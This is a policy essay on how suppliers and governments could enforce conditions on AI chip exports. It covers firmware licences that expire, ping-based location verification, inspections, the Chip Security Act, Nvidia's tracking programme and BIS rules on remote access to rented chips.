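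The United States has wanted for years to cut off servicing of China's chipmaking machines, but most of the machines are Dutch. Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported on American pressure to end servicing of equipment that ASML had already sold there. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban exports to China of all immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, and further restrict their servicing. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) explained that the bill would press allies to adopt the same rules and let Washington act alone if they refused. In August the bill was still a proposal, and Washington was preparing to push the Dutch for a near-total ban, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China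 Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

AI chips need much less maintenance, so ending support for them is a weaker penalty. The buyer would lose bug fixes, security patches and warranty repairs, but its chips would keep working. A skilled buyer can also write much of the software itself. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models commercially, which supports both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

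### A licence that runs out

A supplier could make a chip depend on it by giving the chip permission to work for only a limited time. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version called offline licensing. Chips that already have certain common security features need only new firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

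The licence is a small file with three entries: the identity of one particular chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. The chip starts up and confirms that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, so that the owner can't substitute firmware without the restriction.
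2. It looks for a licence in its memory. The identity must match its own, the number must be higher than that of any licence it has used before, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the regulator's signature must be genuine.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it displays an error and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
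5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The chip never has to be online, because its owner can email a list of chip identities to the regulator and load the signed files by hand. The regulator punishes a breach by no longer signing files. It can do this for one chip, one building or a whole country, and it can reverse the decision by sending new files.

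The less computing each licence allows, the sooner a chip stops after the supplier withholds the next one. Petrie's example licence is for 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so it would use up a licence in about six days and need nearly 300 for five years of constant work. That may be more than the chip can record. The safest way to record used licences is with tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last five years only if each licence lasted about 18 days. With 20 fuses, each licence would have to last three months, which is long enough to finish many training runs. Switching the chip off also forfeits the rest of the current licence, so restarts would use up the fuses faster.

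A buyer expecting trouble could also hoard licences. Petrie proposes to address this with attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own state. Before issuing more licences, the regulator would demand signed proof that the chip had used the earlier ones. Attestation could also prove that the owner had installed the new firmware and could not go back to the old version.

Other attacks are harder to stop. Someone with the right equipment could tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signal or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie accepted that firmware alone can't prevent this, but thought such tampering would be expensive and difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. It would be worse if a regulator's key leaked, because anyone with the key could issue licences. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would reduce that danger, but it would also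 let any one of them block renewals.

Nvidia's published description of the H100 suggests that the chip has the necessary security features, but doesn't give the amount of spare memory available for recording licences. The manufacturer could load the firmware onto new chips before sale, but owners of older chips would have to install it themselves, and a buyer planning to break its promises would have good reason not to. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of further purchases or of the warranty. The supplier would therefore have to threaten slower penalties, the loss of new chips or warranty cover, before it could use the faster penalty of withholding licences for chips already sold.

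*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor would block the AI chip unless the owner installed an update at set intervals, for example every three months. It could also require a valid licence only for computations above a certain size, so an owner without one could still run small models but not train large ones. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could destroy the chip. The design keeps that function separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version is feasible but listed several unsolved technical problems.

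Expiring licences would also help with the fourth test, whether the supplier would act. Somebody in government has to decide to stop deliveries or service, defend that decision and perhaps overrule colleagues who want the sale. But a chip with an expiring licence stops working unless somebody decides to renew the licence, so hesitation hurts the buyer. This advantage disappears if the regulator automates renewals, as Petrie proposed for approved owners in one variant, because somebody must then decide to interrupt them.

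### Switching hardware off remotely

The fastest penalty reportedly exists at the top of the supply chain. According to the same Bloomberg story, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg's sources said ASML could force the shut-off as part of its regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, but Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable".

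ASML meant its ability to turn off TSMC's machines to be used against an invader. It's hard to imagine it being used to enforce a safety commitment, because a shutdown would cut off nearly every buyer of AI chips, including all those that had kept their promises.

Whether AI chips should have anything similar became a public dispute in 2025. After the US government lifted its restrictions on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, meaning hidden access for outsiders. Nvidia denied it, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips do not have such functions and never should.

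Reber's main argument is that a control that can disable a chip is a single point of failure, because a hostile government or criminal who gained access to it could disable the chip too. Nvidia's processors work in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and scientific laboratories as well as AI data centres. He cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users distrusted it because of the government's access. Reber accepts functions such as a phone's "remote wipe", but only as optional software under the user's control.

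These arguments are good ones against a secret or remotely operated switch, but weaker against offline licensing, which the buyer would know about before the sale and which provides no channel for sending commands to the chip. A thief who stole the regulator's key could use it to make unlicensed chips work, but not to stop licensed ones. H100 owners already rely on one company to guard a key, because the chip accepts any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia has also restricted its own products before, limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of them in 2021. Petrie thought that was probably harder to engineer than offline licensing, because the restriction had to distinguish mining from other work.

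Part of Reber's objection still holds, however. An attacker who took a licensing office offline for long enough could halt every chip awaiting renewal, including those used by hospitals. Longer licences would reduce that risk but delay any punishment.

Nvidia's commercial worry also deserves weight, though the company is an interested party. Beijing questioned it over only a suspicion. If suppliers openly sold chips that a foreign regulator could stop, buyers who feared a political dispute would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere. Suppliers would gain power over their customers but have fewer of them.

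### What a buyer loses when the chips stop coming

For now, then, a supplier that wants to punish the user of an AI chip mostly has to rely on refusing the next one. How much this hurts depends on how fast everyone else is buying. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. Suppose a buyer has 10% of the world's computing power on the day its suppliers cut it off, and the world total keeps growing at that rate. The buyer's share after *t* years is

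10% ÷ 2.6ᵗ,

which is 3.8% after one year, 1.5% after two and 0.6% after three. Its share halves about every nine months.

Yet the buyer keeps the computing power it already has, except for chips that break down. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a buyer with a tenth of the world's total at the end of the year would have at least 2.3 million. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a common regulatory threshold, in about 30 hours. No real training run would spread so efficiently over so many chips, but even a tenth of them could reach the threshold in under two weeks. The buyer could still do this two years after the cut-off, with better training methods by then.

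Refusing supply therefore threatens a buyer's competitive position much more than its existing capability. A company that sells AI services would struggle to compete if its share of the world's computing power fell by more than half in a year while its rivals' shares grew. The threat would do far less to deter an army that wants to run one existing model, or a developer that needs a single forbidden training run and can finish it before the next delivery is due.

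The threat also weakens if growth slows. At 1.5-fold a year, the buyer would still have 4.4% after two years, about three times as much as in the first calculation. Epoch AI found that growth in the capacity added each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a faster build-out would need dramatic economic changes.

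Belfield based his case for conditional supply on the premise that state-of-the-art chips are "hard to stockpile". He argued that chips improve so quickly that a hoard goes out of date within months or years, and that a company that can't buy the next generation can't compete at the frontier. At the same growth rate, a buyer that wanted to keep a 10% share without deliveries would need to stockpile 1.6 times its existing computing power to last one year, and almost six times to last two. For two years, a buyer starting with 2.3 million H100-equivalents would need another 13 million, more than half of Nvidia's output for 2026. It would also have to pay to house and power chips that were becoming outdated. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor.

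Belfield is right about buyers who want to stay at the frontier, but a buyer who only wants to reach a fixed level of capability can stockpile quite easily. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days at 40% of peak speed. Old chips also stay useful for longer than "months or even years" suggests. DeepSeek is serving customers with the best chip Huawei makes in 2026, which has about half the processing speed of an H100, a product from 2022.

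Across 2024 and 2025, Huawei also stockpiled foreign logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory, some of it smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that leftover stocks from 2024 and memory smuggled in 2025 could support about 430,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026. In Epoch's model, the stockpile runs out that year. The stockpile gave Huawei time to develop its own supply. This would matter to any government planning to enforce a safety agreement by threatening to cut off a country's supply, because a country that saw the threat coming could stockpile too.

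### Would the supplier go through with it?

Suppliers have seldom withheld chips to enforce a promise, so there is little evidence about their resolve. In September 2025 Taiwan announced curbs on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its representative office there, then suspended them within days. The episode shows that Taiwan is willing to make such a threat against a country that buys few of its chips, but not how long it would maintain one against a major customer.

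Cutting off a large customer is expensive for a supplier. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and analysts expected around 20% in 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*. Bank of America estimated that a full ban on immersion lithography tools and related services for China would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%, before any Chinese retaliation. Most of the pressure for a ban comes from Washington, but ASML and the Netherlands would bear most of the cost. Under the MATCH Act, which addresses this mismatch, the Netherlands could face US sanctions if it did not go along. Coercion by an ally can therefore make a supplier willing to impose a ban, though a government acting under duress will probably not look very hard for breaches.

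Nvidia's annual report for the 2026 financial year described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Bernstein analysts estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI processor market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. As Nvidia sells less in China, it would lose less revenue by stopping sales, but Chinese buyers would also lose less.

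Harsher penalties are also harder to carry out. Withholding next year's chips mainly hurts the buyer's plans, but stopping the chips in a cloud company's data centres would cut off every hospital, bank and laboratory that rents them. The buyer will know this, and if a penalty is ten times as severe but the supplier is twenty times less likely to impose it, it deters only half as much. This is a good reason to choose designs that restrict only large computations over designs that shut everything down.

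### Huawei as a way out

A threat to withhold chips is also weaker if the buyer can get them elsewhere. For Chinese companies the main alternative is Huawei, whose output is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output in computing power, though Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

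Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It put the figure at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. At its estimated rate for 2026, Nvidia ships 81,000 H100-equivalents about every 31 hours. Horinger also relies on foreign manufacturing. Epoch believes it uses Ascend 910B and 910C processors, and laboratories have found dies made by Taiwan's TSMC in both models.

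These figures measure peak processing speed, so they understate how useful Huawei's chips are for running trained models, where memory speed often matters more. Assuming the Ascend 950DT, the version with the faster memory, costs about $20,000, Epoch calculated that it may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, but that the B300 does 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

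DeepSeek's experience supports the same conclusion. The company said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial commercial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample that TechNode reported, the system typically began to answer in about 0.28 seconds and then produced roughly 138 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for each request. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, though the system had cached most of it from earlier requests, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

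There is much less evidence on training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of its V4 model's training, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes far more computation than the later adjustments. A company could make those adjustments on Ascend chips and still depend on Nvidia for the first stage.

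A Chinese company that mainly wants to run models therefore already has a partial alternative to Nvidia's chips, but one that wants to train the largest models probably won't have one this decade. Huawei's supply is also vulnerable. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the logic for Huawei's newest chips, but it can't get EUV machines and prints its best circuits with older DUV ones. The Dutch could restrict this alternative more by ending service on foreign DUV machines in China than Nvidia could by refusing another order, but doing so would also stop production of many chips unrelated to AI.

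## Conditions on where the chips are

A buyer of AI chips can promise to keep them in a particular building, or at least a particular country. Export licences already name a destination, so the promise adds only that the chips will stay there.

A promise about where chips are kept suits a supplier well because it concerns the object the supplier sold. The designer can identify each chip individually, and a chip can be in only one place at a time. The supplier can also check a chip's location without learning anything about the buyer's models, data or customers. Model weights are much harder to track, since a buyer can copy the file to another country while the original stays where it is.

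A supplier who knows where a chip is still doesn't know what it is computing, or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running regional services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A buyer could keep every chip where it promised and still train a dangerous model on all of them. Location still matters for safety because an inspector checking how chips are used has to know which building to visit.

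According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security made one type of bulk authorisation depend on whether the applicant could verify that its chips had not left the approved country. The authorisation was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government soon declined to enforce, so nobody found out how well the requirement would have worked.

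### How many chips end up in the wrong country

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate that Tavenner cites. That is about half the number BIS licensed for China between December 2025 and May 2026, and equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The figure is very uncertain because it has to include undetected smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount at 50% and ten times the known amount at 90%.

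The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled in 2024. This estimate and the 450,000 figure may rest on different methods, so subtracting one from the other, which leaves 310,000 for 2025, doesn't show that smuggling doubled. As a rough comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At the prices implied by the 2024 estimate, that is 20,000 to 28,000 chips, or about 100,000 a year if the pace held.

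Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

US authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This may catch a smuggler in transit, but it is not a practical way to track hundreds of thousands of chips for years after they arrive.

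### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A more practical method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* examined the idea in 2024, and it now usually goes by the name of ping-based location verification:

1. The operator of the scheme sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places near the data centres where the chips belong.
2. A landmark sends a chip a new random number over the internet and starts a clock.
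3. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves which chip answered.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance from which the answer could have come.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. The signal has to go there and back, so

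maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that responds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. The chip is normally much closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

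A slow connection enlarges the area where the chip could be, but no signal can arrive faster than physics allows. An owner who delayed the replies could therefore only make the chip look further away, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that this would look suspicious. Additional landmarks help narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each one.

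The method is much less precise than satellite positioning, but satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 32 km and back in a third of a millisecond, so such accuracy requires a nearby landmark and very little delay. Telling Malaysia from China requires far less accuracy. Hanoi, however, is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China. A supplier can use pings to enforce a condition that chips stay in Malaysia, but not a condition that they stay in a particular data centre, because pings cannot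 detect a move across the street.

Pings are cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The highest figure is about the price of 420 H200s. The chips may not need new hardware either. Petrie, who designed the offline licences, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key.

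The scheme depends on that key remaining secret, and on the chip being switched on and connected. A chip that doesn't respond may have failed, be in a storeroom, be on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security, or have been smuggled. Suppose a buyer has 100,000 chips, of which 500 have gone to China and don't respond, and 1% of the rest are unresponsive for innocent reasons. The operator would see about 1,500 unresponsive chips, only a third of them smuggled. The pattern would be more informative than the total. If 500 chips in the same building all stopped responding in the same week, that would justify sending someone to look.

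### What an inspector can learn from a sample

An inspector with a list of serial numbers doesn't have to look at every chip. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing and the inspector picks *n* at random from the list, the chance of finding all *n* in place is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of a buyer's chips are missing, an inspector needs to check 59 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, it takes 299 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing fraction. It hardly depends on the size of the stock, so 299 checks work about as well for a buyer with 500,000 chips as for one with 50,000.

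Small diversions are the hardest to find this way, but they matter less. If a buyer diverted 1% of 100,000 H100s, those 1,000 chips would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of their peak speed.

Sampling is less practical when there are many buyers, because each one needs its own sample. A single sample from a whole country's chips might show that some are missing, as is already widely suspected, but it would not clear or incriminate any particular company. Testing 100 buyers to see whether each is missing 1% of its chips would take 29,900 checks. Each sample also has to be drawn from the buyer's entire list of chips, so an inspector may need to visit many buildings to check a few chips in each.

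The timing of inspections matters as well. The Malaysian shell company that CNAS described passed its inspection and then shipped the chips to China. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because an owner with enough warning can prepare for them. Even a surprise visit establishes only where the chips were that day, and frequent surprise visits to data centres across Asia would require a lot of BIS's resources. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the administration requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year, and that even this would not fully close its resource gap.

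### CSET's comparison

The fullest assessment of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They considered five ways to establish where a chip is:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which chips go to the inspector
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools, which keep a record of an owner's equipment
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to

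Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. In a video inspection, for example, the owner normally holds the camera, so the supplier has to trust the party it is checking.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings in these simulations. Pings also scale better, since an extra chip adds little work for a landmark but may require another trip by an inspector. CSET concluded that the best system would probably rely on pings and add a small number of physical inspections.

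The result holds in every scenario, but the scenarios are all runs of a model and share its assumptions about how each method performs. They show that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular choice of inputs, but not how many chips a real system would find. The comparison also favours pings in a way that matters for punishment, because a missing reply is only a lead, whereas an inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence. CSET recommends inspections for this kind of follow-up.

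The researchers were cautious about the overall benefit of location checks. They expected the checks, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warned of significant shortcomings that they thought others had neglected. Feldgoise said the added expense could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

CSET's advice on who should run the system may matter as much as its choice of method. A ping can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but somebody has to know whether it should be there. CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CNAS (2025) had suggested that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, and IAPS had recommended a central registry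 of chips. Without such a record, a supplier might find a chip in the wrong country but be unable to tell which of its owners sent it there.

CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. If a chip designer ran them, its own checks could give it reason to stop selling to its customers.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The bill doesn't prescribe a single method. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable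 way to verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

The condition's enforceability would depend on which of the accepted mechanisms Commerce chose. They include periodic on-site audits or inventories, signed statements by companies, and pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes pings as the toughest option. With pings, Commerce could check a promise about location every day, whereas signed statements would mostly be further promises. The text also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which would let a reluctant department do less.

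The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to act, and the committee extended this to a year. Rehman considers that far too long and suspects industry pressure. The technology probably doesn't require a year. Manufacturers could introduce location checks in as little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate reported by Transformer. If Congress enacts the bill in December 2026 and Commerce uses the whole year, chips could be exported without location checks until December 2027, by which time the world's AI computing power may have more than doubled.

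In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two other chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing denounced the curbs (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures "for the first time", according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote the next day that Scott's approval had been the last one needed and that leaders expected to release the package within days. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

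The chip industry has fought the bill mainly on practical grounds. In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a feasibility study first. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that using the defence bill to pass the requirements is stifling debate on a new kind of export control.

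Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private. In an MIT Technology Review interview, relayed by Newsroom America, he recalled the company's representatives answering technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence, but it fits with what Nvidia has since done.

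The industry also worries that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report their location and will turn to Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A ping also needs no backdoor or kill switch, and it doesn't expose the data on the chip. These are good answers on privacy, though a buyer that distrusts Washington may not believe them. For now, Huawei makes too few chips for most buyers to switch, which is a stronger answer to the industry's worry.

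### Nvidia's own checks

On 30 November 2026, three days before Scott's endorsement, Nvidia announced that it would check the location of some customers' chips without waiting for a law. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their processors are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia said it wanted to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

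Nvidia's location-checking software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and uses server data and signal delay to assess whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location checks are hard to call infeasible when the largest chip designer runs them at that scale, though 100,000 is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for requiring emerging overseas cloud providers to track GPU locations.

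Nvidia can withhold official partner status from cloud companies that refuse to join the monitoring programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Nvidia would be policing its own customers, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid, and a smuggler's shell company may not want to become a partner.

Nvidia's earlier checks show that a supplier may stop selling to a customer when it can't get an answer about where its chips are. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that the company had begun checking on chips after delivery the year before, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). Malaysia's government blocked Nvidia from visiting one site, which Teter said led him to put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list. He could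 not remember how many servers remained unaccounted for.

Nvidia could act on a failed check alone. A government normally has to prove a breach before it can fine anyone, but it could write licences that make it a breach to leave pings unanswered for a set period or to refuse entry to an inspector. The buyer would then have to show that its chips were still in place, which is easy if it has kept its promise.

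## Conditions on who uses the chips and for what

A chip can pass every location check in the right building in Malaysia while a barred company rents it from another country. Suppliers therefore also ask for promises about who uses the chips and for what. Export licences often combine three such promises: that the buyer is who it says it is, that no barred party rents the chips, and that nobody uses them for a barred purpose.

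A supplier can get stronger evidence about who buys its chips than about who later uses them, and the weakest evidence is about what they are used for. Suppose a hospital group orders 1,000 chips to train a model that finds tumours in scans. The supplier can look up the group's owners and address in public registers. If the group later rents half of the chips to an arms manufacturer, there will be a contract and payment records, but the group holds them. If the group's own researchers use the chips in the evenings for an army project, there may be no evidence outside the project.

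### Screening the buyer

An exporter screens a buyer by tracing its ownership from the registered shareholders up to individuals or a parent company at the top, then checking all the names against the Entity List and similar lists. Specialised software automates much of this using corporate filings and other public information. IAPS, in its 2026 report on near-term verification, judged such screening an effective way to find concealed owners and to stop barred companies from buying through intermediaries.

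The same report warns that ownership screening works before export but can't be used to monitor buyers afterwards. A buyer shows an exporter its records because it wants the chips. Once it has them, it can sell them, rent them out or change owners without telling anyone. An exporter that repeated the search every year would probably notice a new registered owner, but it wouldn't find out about chips that had been transferred privately.

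Screening also finds only recorded links. If the owner of a shell company is a friend of the real buyer and has no other business with him, the search will not connect them. Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of CNAS suggested that chip sellers also verify customers' addresses, forbid resale by contract, audit their distributors' sales data and let employees report smuggling anonymously, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). Anonymous reporting may be the most useful of these, because a front company that passes a database check still needs staff to unpack and reship the servers, and they could report it.

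All of this assumes that the seller wants to know the truth. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers to China through "cut-out" companies in Southeast Asia. One of the three was a Supermicro co-founder and board member, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. The charges are allegations, and the company itself was not a defendant.

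If the accusation is true, an executive at the seller knew that the customers in the company's records were not the real ones, so no screening software would have helped. The servers were worth slightly more than all the licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending in October 2026.

### Screening the tenant

A cloud provider checks a new customer much as a bank does, by asking for a company registration, a means of payment and perhaps the names of the owners. Once the customer starts renting chips, the provider can also see where the customer connects from, who pays the bills and how many chips are in use, and compare this with what the customer said at the start. If a three-person design studio suddenly rents 2,000 chips, for example, the provider has a reason to ask why.

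The provider can also penalize a tenant by closing its account in minutes, which a chip seller cannot do. A tenant who owns no chips then has nothing to compute with, though it keeps any model weights it has already downloaded. Renting gives the supplier more leverage after the deal is done than any other way of supplying computing power.

Getting providers to use that leverage on a government's behalf is difficult. Until November 2026, US export rules gave them little reason to do so. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company barred from buying H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in a neighbouring country. The Institute for Security and Technology called renting "a path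 of least resistance" for restricted companies.

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud providers verify their customers, according to Fenwick's *Latest Updates in Trade Controls for the Tech Sector*. The January 2026 terms for selling H200 chips to China also restricted who could use chips remotely, but only for chips sold under those terms.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

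BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS decides each application on its merits.

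A tenant's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, regardless of where the data centre is. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

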